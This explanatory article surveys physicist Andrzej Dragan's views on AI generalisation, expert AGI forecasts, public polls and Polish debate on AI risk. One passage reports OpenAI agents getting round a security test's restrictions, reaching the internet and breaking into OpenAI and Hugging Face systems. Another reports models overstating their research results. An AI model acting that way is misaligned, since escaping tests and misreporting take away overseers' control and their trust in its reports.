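# Andrzej Dragan on the speed of AI progress and the arrival of AGI

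## Andrzej Dragan's public statements on AI since 2023

Andrzej Dragan is a theoretical physicist at the University of Warsaw, a photographer and filmmaker, and one of Poland's best-known popularisers of science. He studies relativistic quantum information, or how fast motion and gravity affect quantum phenomena such as entanglement. According to *Special Guest*, his speaker biography for the Women in Tech Summit in Warsaw, he has written more than 50 papers and leads a research group in that field. In October 2025 he published *Quo vAIdis* (Otwarte, Kraków), a popular book on artificial intelligence in which he argues that language models do more than repeat their training data.

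Before he wrote about AI, Dragan was already a well-known physicist with an interest in contested ideas. In 2020 he and the physicist Artur Ekert published "The Quantum Principle of Relativity". The paper argues that some of the strangeness of quantum theory follows from relativity if the theory allows observers who move faster than light. According to Women in Tech Summit's *Andrzej Dragan* (2024), it could prove to be the most important advance on quantum theory since Einstein. In *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, a question-and-answer session from June 2026, Dragan told a reader that there were now five papers on the subject, and that the first had drawn four or five critical comments, none of which had convinced its authors. His account is more restrained than the conference organiser's, which matters here because some of the views on AI attributed to him are also in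 a conference organiser's words.

Dragan's first popular book, *Kwantechizm, czyli klatka na ludzi* (2019), explains relativity and quantum mechanics almost without formulas. The title joins "quantum" to "catechism", and the subtitle means "a cage for people". In *Pułapka na ludzi myślących*, Borek (2021) praised the physics as reliable and vividly told but listed serious errors in the history, including a false account of the Galileo affair and mistakes in quoting Einstein. Borek, who writes from a pontifical university, also resented the book's hostility to religion, which may have made the verdict harsher. But readers can check the historical errors whatever their views on religion, and those errors are a reason for some care when Dragan writes outside physics.

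Dragan's biographies list quantum optics, relativity and quantum field theory as his research fields. None mentions research on AI, though they may have left out an occasional paper. On his Wykop profile, *andrzejdragan*, he says he was active "in the previous millennium" on the Amiga demoscene, where hobbyists wrote audiovisual programs to show off what a home computer could do. He speaks about AI as a physicist and populariser who can program, so his opinion on when it will match people has to be judged on his argument for it.

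### What a date for AGI refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence is AI that clearly surpasses the best people in nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as AGI or superintelligence.

The definition of AGI doesn't specify whether "a person" means an average office worker or a leading specialist. It also doesn't specify whether AGI arrives when a system is able to do the work or when employers have handed the work over to it. These choices move the date by years even when nobody's expectations change. For example, a forecaster might expect that by 2030 an AI system will be able to do any desk job as well as a typical employee, and that by 2040 employers will have handed most of those jobs to AI. That forecaster would date AGI to 2030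 if it means the ability and to 2040 if it means the handover.

Reported dates for AGI can also mislead when they leave out probabilities. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of AGI by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another, several years later, might mention either year in an interview. If a newspaper prints the earlier year without the percentage, it presents an unlikely outcome as a prediction. Some statements that sound like forecasts are also conditional. A speaker who says what will happen "if progress continues at this rate" isn't predicting that it will.

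Dragan also jokes often. Borek noticed him winking at the reader every few pages of *Kwantechizm*, and Dragan answers the public in the same way. When a Wykop user asked how much he earned, he replied that as a photographer he used to laugh about having the best-paid job in the world, since 1/125 of a second of work could, with some luck, pay for a good car. If a remark about machines overtaking people were clipped from an hour of talk in this tone, readers would need the context to judge whether it was a forecast.

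### The record from 2023 to 2026

A partial search of Polish media found no statement in which Dragan gives a date or probability for AGI or superintelligence. It also found no dated remarks by him about AI from 2023 or 2024, though his interviews may well contain some. The datable statements it found begin with *Quo vAIdis* in October 2025 and are about what AI is and what it can already do.

The book's question, set out in its preface, is whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, according to *Quo vAIdis* (2025), a review by the computer scientist Janusz Zalewski for the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI). The review also quotes Dragan on a program he wrote when he was young. Dragan writes that, by an evolutionary process, it "learned" clever behaviour "which I had not thought of, although I was the author". This recollection concerns one small program, far below AGI,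 and contains no forecast. It does show his interest in the idea that a programmer can build something without foreseeing what it will do, but that idea doesn't imply any particular date for AGI.

Zalewski, a computer scientist, had also seen Dragan on television in 2025, shortly before reading the book, and disliked the performance. In the review, Zalewski describes pretentious pronouncements before a deferential interviewer and remarks that not everyone who speaks loudly, quickly and with unmatched self-confidence is right. The book then won Zalewski over within a few pages. The review doesn't repeat any of the pronouncements or name the programme, so it offers little evidence of Dragan's views on AI timelines.

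The strongest-sounding claims come from an advertisement. Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions* appeared some time after the book, to announce his return to the conference's stage. In the organiser's paraphrase, Dragan warns of algorithms that "already understand human psychology better than we do" and manipulate behaviour through social media. The text also describes digital systems "rapidly outsmarting their own creators". Both claims are about the present, and neither requires AGI. In the announcement's own example, programmers who may not know how to play chess write programs that defeat grandmasters. Such a program surpasses its author at one game and can do nothing else. Only the word "rapidly" concerns pace, and it is the organiser's. The organiser also asks whether AI will "ultimately outpace human intellect",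 but leaves the answer to the keynote.

The record doesn't show whether Dragan's tone has changed since 2023, because it has no early and late answers to the same question, such as whether language models understand anything or how soon they might do a scientist's job. It does show a change of subject. The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit says it introduced Dragan two years earlier as a guide to quantum mechanics and relativity, while its later announcement is almost wholly about AI. That change may simply reflect an organiser advertising a speaker's newest book, so it doesn't show that Dragan has become more alarmed or more excited.

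Dragan's confident manner also does not show how sure he is of any forecast. TVN24's *Andrzej Dragan o zamiłowaniu do fizyki i postrzeganiu jej przez społeczeństwo* summarises an undated television conversation with the journalist Piotr Jacoń, in which Dragan contrasted religion, whose tool is faith, with science, where nothing is "for certain". He added that science works because it does not depend on how things seem to people, however eminent. He was talking about physics, but the same standard applies to a physicist's impressions of AI, including his own.

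Dragan's latest recorded statements are from June 2026. Around 4 June, he joined Wykop, a Polish link-sharing and discussion site, to announce a question-and-answer session for the 24th. He wrote that for some time he had been doing what he could to limit his presence "in public circulation", but would gladly make an exception for the site's users. When a user at the session wished him further success, especially in popularising science, Dragan thanked the user and said he was now counting on colleagues for that, having already talked more than enough himself.

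These remarks, which came eight months after his book on AI, concern public appearances and popularising science in general, and give no sign of second thoughts about AI. When another user asked what he was working on, Dragan said he was teaching himself a part of physics he had so far avoided, for a project already some months old. He had also just finished a paper with a student on detecting quantum entanglement through the event horizon of a black hole, and had started on an album of his old photographic portraits.

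## Dragan's argument that AI does more than repeat its training data

In *Quo vAIdis*, Dragan argues that language models can solve problems whose answers are not in their training data. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that learn to predict text. The fullest account of the argument is Janusz Zalewski's review for PTI, which follows the book chapter by chapter.

Dragan starts from the evolutionary program whose behaviour surprised him when he was young. Such programs typically generate many variants of a solution, keep the ones that do best, alter them at random and repeat. The programmer chooses the task and the scoring but doesn't write the solution. The example therefore counts against the old objection that a computer can only do what its programmer already knew how to do. It doesn't show that the program was thinking, since evolution also produces clever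 solutions in plants.

Dragan then discusses how people could fool ChatGPT. These tricks lead to the parrot objection, the claim that language models only recombine text from their training data and understand nothing. Zalewski asks whether AI just fishes correct answers out of a bottomless store of existing data or has some ability to solve problems that the data doesn't contain. Solving such problems is called generalisation. A correct answer to a famous riddle is poor evidence of generalisation, because the model could have memorised the answer. If someone alters the riddle so that the famous answer is wrong and the model still gives it, the model is probably relying on memory.

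### Analogy and compression

Dragan first argues, using examples from experiments, that the quality of an AI system depends heavily on how well it recognises analogies, because this lets it handle problems whose exact wording it has not encountered. For example, a model that can work out when two approaching trains will meet could also work out how long two taps take to fill a bath. In both cases, the solution is to add the two rates and divide the total distance or volume by the sum.

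An algorithm reported in August 2026 generalises in a similar way. According to Spider's Web's *Algorytm nie zgaduje następnego ruchu. Buduje własne teorie* (2026), it breaks the changes it observes into simple components such as movement and rotation, then combines these in new ways. It learns short, reusable rules rather than memorising whole sequences. This shows a machine can generalise by combining rules, but not that ChatGPT does so on any particular problem.

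Dragan next turns to compression, which means storing the same information in less space. According to a summary by the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, he holds that compression can measure intelligence, because compressing data well requires finding deep and non-obvious patterns in it. The summary links this idea to the Hutter Prize. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched the prize in 2006 with 50,000 euros for the "lossless compression of human knowledge", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*. "Lossless" means a program can rebuild the original exactly from the compressed version.

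A list of the first 100 square numbers illustrates the idea, though the example is not Dragan's. Written out from 1, 4 and 9 up to 10,000, the squares take 358 digits. The rule "n times n, for n from 1 to 100" fits on one short line and reproduces them all. The same rule also gives the 101st square, 10,201, so looking for the shortest description of the list has produced something that works beyond it.

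Predicting text and compressing it are closely related. A compression program can save space by predicting each word and using shorter codes for the more likely words. In the ideal case, a word given probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to store, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. A language model can fairly be described as a machine that merely guesses the next word, as it often is in the parrot objection, but the best way to guess the next number in a list of squares, for example, is to find the rule that produces the list.

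Dragan's example of compression is Copernicus's theory, which used the same observations as earlier theories but described the planets' motion much more simply. But a simpler theory can still be wrong. Copernicus built the planets' paths out of circles, which Kepler later replaced with ellipses.

A rule can also fit every known case and fail on the next one. Suppose someone marks points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line and counts the regions inside. For one to five points, the largest counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which suggests each new point doubles the number. But six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. Good compression is a reason to expect a rule to generalise, but testing the rule requires new cases.

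In the second part of the book, Dragan explains how neural networks work. He covers backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections after each error, and the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Zalewski says the aim is to convince readers that the models of 2025 do far more than manipulate large data sets statistically. Explaining the mechanism isn't enough to show whether that is true, because sceptics describe the same mechanism and conclude the opposite.

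### Zalewski's verdict on the book

Zalewski had read many books on the subject and found Dragan's explanations more precise than any he had seen before. He called the account of neural networks astonishingly simple and the whole book "a real gem". He enjoyed the polemical style, which often made him smile and kept him in suspense.

Zalewski's main criticism was that the book is somewhat carelessly edited and gives no references. He wrote that he would throw out any student who brought him a draft with such gaps, whatever it said. The gaps also weaken the argument, because the step about analogy relies on experiments, and a reader who doubts Dragan's interpretation of them has no references to follow.

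Zalewski complained that in the television interview Dragan made pretentious pronouncements, proposed funding for colleagues' research, and repeatedly held up to the camera a black cover that was impossible to read. These complaints are about manners and have no bearing on whether the argument is right. The praise is good evidence that the technical explanations are sound, because it comes from a computer scientist. It is weaker evidence for the book's conclusion, because the review doesn't include the case against it.

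### The case that AI does not think

Several Polish academics have made that case. Three of the four papers discussed below predate *Quo vAIdis*, and the fourth doesn't mention Dragan, so none is a reply to the book.

Aleksander Piecuch (2024) argued in *Komputery nie myślą* ("Computers don't think") that AI consists of complex logical and mathematical operations that have nothing to do with human thinking. To process language, a program turns each word into a list of numbers that places it near words with similar meanings or contexts. In Piecuch's example, the nearest neighbours of "house" include "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage". A program can find these neighbours without any experience of houses. Piecuch also asked whether the intelligence people see in their devices is really human intelligence that programmers have put into algorithms.

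Dragan's evolved program and neural networks are both counterexamples to that last suggestion. In a neural network, people write the learning procedure but don't choose the resulting connections. Piecuch's paper also opens with a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the ability to notice relationships and use them to solve problems, which is close to what Dragan says about analogy. The definition doesn't specify how the relationships must be noticed, so a machine could be intelligent even if its operations were nothing like a person's.

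Piotr Durka, who like Dragan works at the University of Warsaw, gave a more testable version of the objection in *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* (2025). He compared a student who has only read a book of problems with their answers to one who has at least tried to solve them. He cited an October 2024 paper in which language models scored clearly worse when testers changed small details of standard problems, such as names or numbers. A new name doesn't change the reasoning a problem needs, so the drop suggests that the models were matching patterns from their training data. This is direct evidence against generalisation, but only for the models of that time. Durka noted that the paper came out just before OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

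Durka also warned against an "extrapolation error". In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that building a brain was possible within ten years. The resulting Human Brain Project received about a billion euros but didn't build one. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 neurons since 1986, yet they still can't reproduce even its basic behaviour on a computer. Durka thought people make a similar mistake when they believe that scale alone will turn AI into an all-knowing oracle.

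The worm is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon copy a human brain, but it is less relevant to AI that isn't a copy of one. Durka himself stressed this difference, writing that comparing AI with the brain makes as much sense as calling aeroplanes artificial birds, and nobody expects aeroplanes to lay eggs. But aeroplanes do fly, and AI might likewise do intellectual work without thinking as people do.

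In *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy*, Przemysław Biecek, who directs a centre for trustworthy AI in Warsaw, based his argument on AI failures. He ran a poll on the most spectacular AI blunders of 2025 to counter talk of imminent AGI. One of the two top entries was Exdrog, a Polish company that had made the best offer in a road maintenance tender, at 15.5 million złoty. Asked to justify the low price, it submitted 280 pages of AI-written explanation that cited tax rulings, some of which didn't exist, and the appeals body excluded it. The other was the consulting firm Deloitte, which refunded part of its fee after an AI-assisted report for the Australian government cited nonexistent academic papers.

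Biecek attributed the blunders to language models having no concepts and filling gaps with whatever fits. In Polskie Radio's *Polish AI expert warns chatbots are built to persuade* (2025), he added that their design makes answers appear correct. The blunders are strong evidence that the systems of 2025 were too unreliable to replace a professional without checks, and so were not AGI. They are weaker evidence for the parrot objection, because a system that could only repeat its sources would have cited real rulings. Biecek also set a high bar for AGI, since the version he argued against would have will and consciousness as well as ability. He granted that nobody knows what algorithms will never be able to do.

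Other Polish academics expect more of AI. In *From calculators to digital intelligent beings*, slides for a talk in Warsaw, Duch (2025) wrote that a "technological tsunami is coming" and asked whether AI agents are a new kind of intelligent being.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Piórkowski and Gajer (2025), two sceptics in Kraków, wrote in *AI is coming, czyli swobodne rozważania nad sztuczną inteligencją* that there was "absolutely no chance" of any existing AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros have real part 1/2. The hypothesis was a good test of generalisation because no proof existed for a model to memorise.

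Piórkowski and Gajer submitted their paper in August 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Piórkowski and Gajer had written only about the systems of their own time, so the proof doesn't strictly contradict them. But they had used the hypothesis as a test to show how far AI was from real intelligence, and an AI system passed it 15 months after they submitted their paper.

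The proof refutes the simplest form of the parrot objection, that a model only retrieves answers people have already written. The proof also could not merely look convincing, as the tax rulings did, because Lean would have rejected a false step. Defenders of the objection can still argue that Claude recombined known techniques, and they may well be right, as they would be about many human proofs. But if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had left open for 167 years, we can no longer infer much from the objection about what AI will be unable to do.

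The proof is less clear evidence of what AI can do alone. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude might not have found that approach without an expert's help.

Whether Claude understood the proof depends on what "understanding" means. If it means using ideas correctly on a new problem, the proof is strong evidence of understanding in mathematics. If it means conscious grasp, or thinking as people do, the proof is no evidence either way, because Lean checks the steps and not the process that found them. Piecuch says AI lacks consciousness, emotion and the ability to solve complex problems, and the proof is evidence against only the last of these claims. If AGI means the ability to do a person's intellectual work, when it arrives depends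 on understanding in the first sense.

Success in mathematics also may not carry over to fields without a proof checker. Nauka w Polsce's *Sztuczna inteligencja na tropie kwantowej grawitacji* (2026) explains that a proved theorem doesn't depend on future experiments, while a physical theory can pass thousands of tests and still turn out to be wrong. In late November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, an OpenAI physicist with ties to Stanford University, published a preprint on quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's general relativity. He wrote it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran claims considerable progress, but other scientists are sceptical so far, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* (2026). Even if the mathematics is flawless, only observations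 can show whether the theory describes nature.

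## Whether experts and the public have underestimated AI progress

Dragan's argument about generalisation implies that many people underestimate what AI can do. In the statements described above, he doesn't explain why they would also misjudge how fast it is improving, so the link between the two is an inference. Someone who accepts the parrot objection will expect progress to stall when companies run out of good text and will take each failure as a permanent limit, while someone who agrees with Dragan that models learn rules will expect later versions to fix many of those failures.

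The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a model could generalise well and still improve slowly. Someone who thinks of models as parrots could still expect test scores to rise quickly, as long as companies keep adding training text that resembles the tests.

The closest thing to a remark by Dragan about the pace of AI progress is a second-hand account by Adam Walanus on a personal web page, adamwalanus.pl's *AI, sztuczna inteligencja* (2024). Walanus recalls Dragan once saying that he gave an AI a task his eight-year-old son couldn't manage, and realised that it was better than the boy and always would be. Walanus doesn't say what the task was or when Dragan said this. If Dragan meant a single task, the claim is modest, since a calculator also stays ahead of a child at long division as the child grows up. If he meant intellectual work in general, the claim amounts to a forecast of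 AGI within about a decade, because AI would have to reach an adult's level before the boy did to stay ahead of him. But Walanus's account has too little detail to show that Dragan meant this.

The Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit also credits Dragan with pointing out the paradox that people have learned to create advanced AI but fundamentally don't understand how it works. If that is right, nobody can work out from theory what the next model will be able to do, and forecasters have to extrapolate from the last few models. They are likely to make mistakes, but they could overestimate progress as well as underestimate it.

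### Expert forecasts and what happened

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers on when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The researchers' combined forecasts were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery.

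Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that checks the early forecasts of this panel of 352 experts, calls their accuracy "mind-boggling". The panel predicted in 2016 that AI would soon be writing history essays for school, which few journalists or technology executives would have said then. Events fell outside the experts' 90 per cent confidence ranges only once. That one clear miss was an overestimate of AI, which the experts had been 90 per cent sure would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by the time of the essay.

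This is good evidence against the idea that experts always underestimate AI progress, but a 90 per cent range can cover many years, so the outcome can easily fall within it. The check could also cover only the tasks that the experts expected soonest, because the forecasts for harder tasks came due later or are still open.

One of those harder tasks was mathematical research. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would routinely and independently prove theorems good enough for top journals, and the median answer was about four decades. Rotkiewicz (2026) writes in *Zabije nas AI?* that ten years later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks. Alpöge guided the work, so the proof doesn't quite meet the survey's description. Even so, a researcher who expected AI to need until about 2060 to write publishable mathematics can hardly have expected such a proof in 2026.

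The same researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061, according to *Viewpoint*, the journal version of the paper. Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the question in later surveys, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" if science continues without major disruption. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date was 2047 in the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

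The forecast date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and the most likely explanation is that they surprised many researchers. Neither date has arrived, so the revision doesn't show that 2047 is right or that 2060 was wrong. The question also sets a higher bar than AGI as defined above, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines have to be cheaper as well as better, so a researcher could consistently expect AGI well before 2047.

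AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers when it would be possible to build machines that could do any job, rather than any task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. But jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better could do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to how each question was worded. The median date is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, although the shift between 2022 and 2023 is decent evidence that AI progress had surprised researchers.

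Forecasting tournaments give a cleaner test because their questions have definite answers within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on subjects including AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. The experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

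The institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated the speed of progress across them, though the experts did so by less. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. This pattern is harder to put down to chance than a single 8.6 per cent event, which a well-calibrated forecaster will see happen about one time in twelve.

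Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier exercise, which AI Safety Poland uses to illustrate how hard it is to predict technology. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised forecasts of how well the best models would do on a benchmark of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

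Experts and professional forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, but some other forecasts about machines were too optimistic. Markram's artificial brain never arrived, and the 2016 panel was too hopeful about *Angry Birds*. Forecasters' disagreements with one another are also larger than any of these corrections. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit predictions, was that AGI would arrive in early 2030, some 17 years before the researchers' date for their more demanding milestone.

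### How fast AI is improving now

Aleksander Mądry, who works on safety at OpenAI, described the pace of AI progress in a Polish podcast in November 2026. According to Rotkiewicz, he said that AI systems sometimes struggled with secondary-school problems two years earlier, reached the level of mathematical olympiads a year earlier, and were now taking on the Millennium problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set prizes. An OpenAI model needed 15 minutes to solve a theoretical problem that Mądry and his collaborators had failed to solve for years, though it drew on his earlier work. Mądry expects that by about May 2027 people will be unable to compete with AI in mathematics.

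Mądry's employer sells these models, so his impressions deserve some caution, but the milestones don't depend on them. Within days of the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI announced almost simultaneously that their models had solved another major problem, VP versus VNP. The problem is, roughly, whether there are calculations in algebra for which no fast method can exist. Both companies say there are.

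AI may be progressing unusually fast in mathematics, so a broader measure is useful. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Capabilities Index. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare old and new models even if they took different tests. In a data insight on the index, Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

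At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. GPT-6 Astra was still new in late September and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so this gain took perhaps half that time. This suggests that progress has not slowed. It is much weaker evidence that progress is speeding up, because scores jump when new models come out and a single jump can land above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied the record (Epoch AI, "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", November 2026), so models from two companies have reached about the same level.

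No score on the scale is defined as AGI. A rise of 14 points shows that models are passing harder tests, but not how many more points they would need to do a scientist's or an accountant's whole job. Nobody can use the trend to predict when AGI will arrive without first deciding what score counts as human-level, and the benchmarks were never designed to determine that.

One of Epoch AI's own results points the other way. "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) tested two models on a problem that human researchers had recently solved: inventing a better method for training AI. The models hadn't seen the human solution, and they spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

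Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar outcome for two unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers.

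These failures matter for timelines because many of the shortest ones are based on the assumption that AI will soon take over AI research and speed up its own development. The experiments suggest that in mid-2026 AI could do much of the labour but was poor at finding good new ideas and at judging whether it had found one. This is easier to reconcile with the Riemann proof if progress depends on the task rather than being a single quantity. A model can use a proof checker to find out at once that a step is wrong, whereas an experiment in training AI is slow, expensive and easy to misread.

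The human method was also a demanding standard. Most people who work in AI have never invented a training method that others adopted, so a model could fail this test and still do a typical engineer's job.

### What the polls measure

Surveys of the public seem at first to contradict the idea that people underestimate AI. "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly.

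But "too fast" is a judgement about what speed would be good, not an estimate of the speed. Of two people who expect AGI in 2040, one might find that alarming and the other disappointing. Someone who thinks chatbots are overrated might also say that AI is developing too fast, because companies are pushing unreliable products into schools and hospitals. That person would be counted among the worried 64 per cent despite expecting very little from the technology.

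The same problem affects questions about danger. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (Our World in Data, November 2026) includes this poll among the five surveys it compares. The figure is a little more informative about expectations, since someone certain that AI would never become very capable would have no reason for concern. But it can't be used to work out when people expect such AI to arrive, because they can worry about an event they consider unlikely or a century away.

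Ipsos (2026), in "Global Attitudes on AI 2026", surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Poles may share the European nervousness, but that doesn't show whether they expect AI to match them in five years or fifty. To find out whether the public underestimates progress, a pollster would have to ask what AI can do today, or by what year it will do a specific task, and compare the answers with AI's actual progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its experts. The polls above are evidence of anxiety about AI, but they don't establish whether most people's expectations are too low.

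### Marciniak, Sankowski and Growiec

In Poland the argument in autumn 2026 was mostly about warnings. Marcin Marciniak, dean of mathematics, physics and informatics at the University of Gdańsk, noted that warnings about AI tend to appear just when a company announces a new model. In naTemat's *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, he said a sceptic should ask whether this is coincidence or clever marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, since a product that frightens its own makers sounds powerful. But several companies now release models throughout the year, so a warning on almost any date would fall close to a launch.

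Marciniak said in the interview that each new model is better and handles more complicated tasks. Marciniak also described an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got round the restrictions of an internal security test, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team had to stop them. Marciniak argued that exceeding the testers' expectations is not the same as taking control. That is fair, but the testers were specialists at a leading laboratory, and this time they had underestimated their own system.

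Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist and mathematician, was blunter. When Czarnecka (2026) asked him in *Czy AI nas zabije?* whether we are all going to die, he said we certainly would, of old age. For almost two weeks the media had been repeating warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sankowski called such prophecies the work of incompetent people who had not studied the problem for long, and objected that people control AI and decide how to use it. He also dismissed the idea that AI will copy itself between computers like a virus, because language models are too big. That is true for most home computers, but not for data centres.

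Czarnecka pointed out that Coxon's warning was conditional. Coxon had said that current models are not intelligent enough to outwit people on the scale extinction would require, but worried about what a race between companies might later produce. How worrying this is depends on the pace of AI progress, which Sankowski's objections don't address. A few days after Coxon's remarks, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down work on AI. Marciniak's question about motives applies to these executives too, although calling for a slowdown would be an unusual way to promote a new model.

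Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, expects superintelligence within several to a dozen or so years. This is far sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task. Growiec also disagrees with Sankowski about the media. The title of a March 2026 interview on Growiec's list of publications describes how little the media debate the subject as shocking. The two complaints are compatible, since newspapers can ignore a subject for months and then cover it badly.

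Growiec accepts that AI had done very little for economic growth by mid-2025, and attributes this to the many tasks it could not yet take over. As long as a job needs a person for some steps, that person limits how much gets done. If a report takes ten hours and AI can do half the work instantly, the report still takes five hours, so output at most doubles, however good the AI becomes at its half. If AI then learns the other half, the limit disappears. On this account, people could see little change in productivity for years and conclude that AI had stalled, even though it was steadily learning the remaining steps. But productivity would look just as flat if AI never learned those steps, so people can't tell from the figures which is happening.
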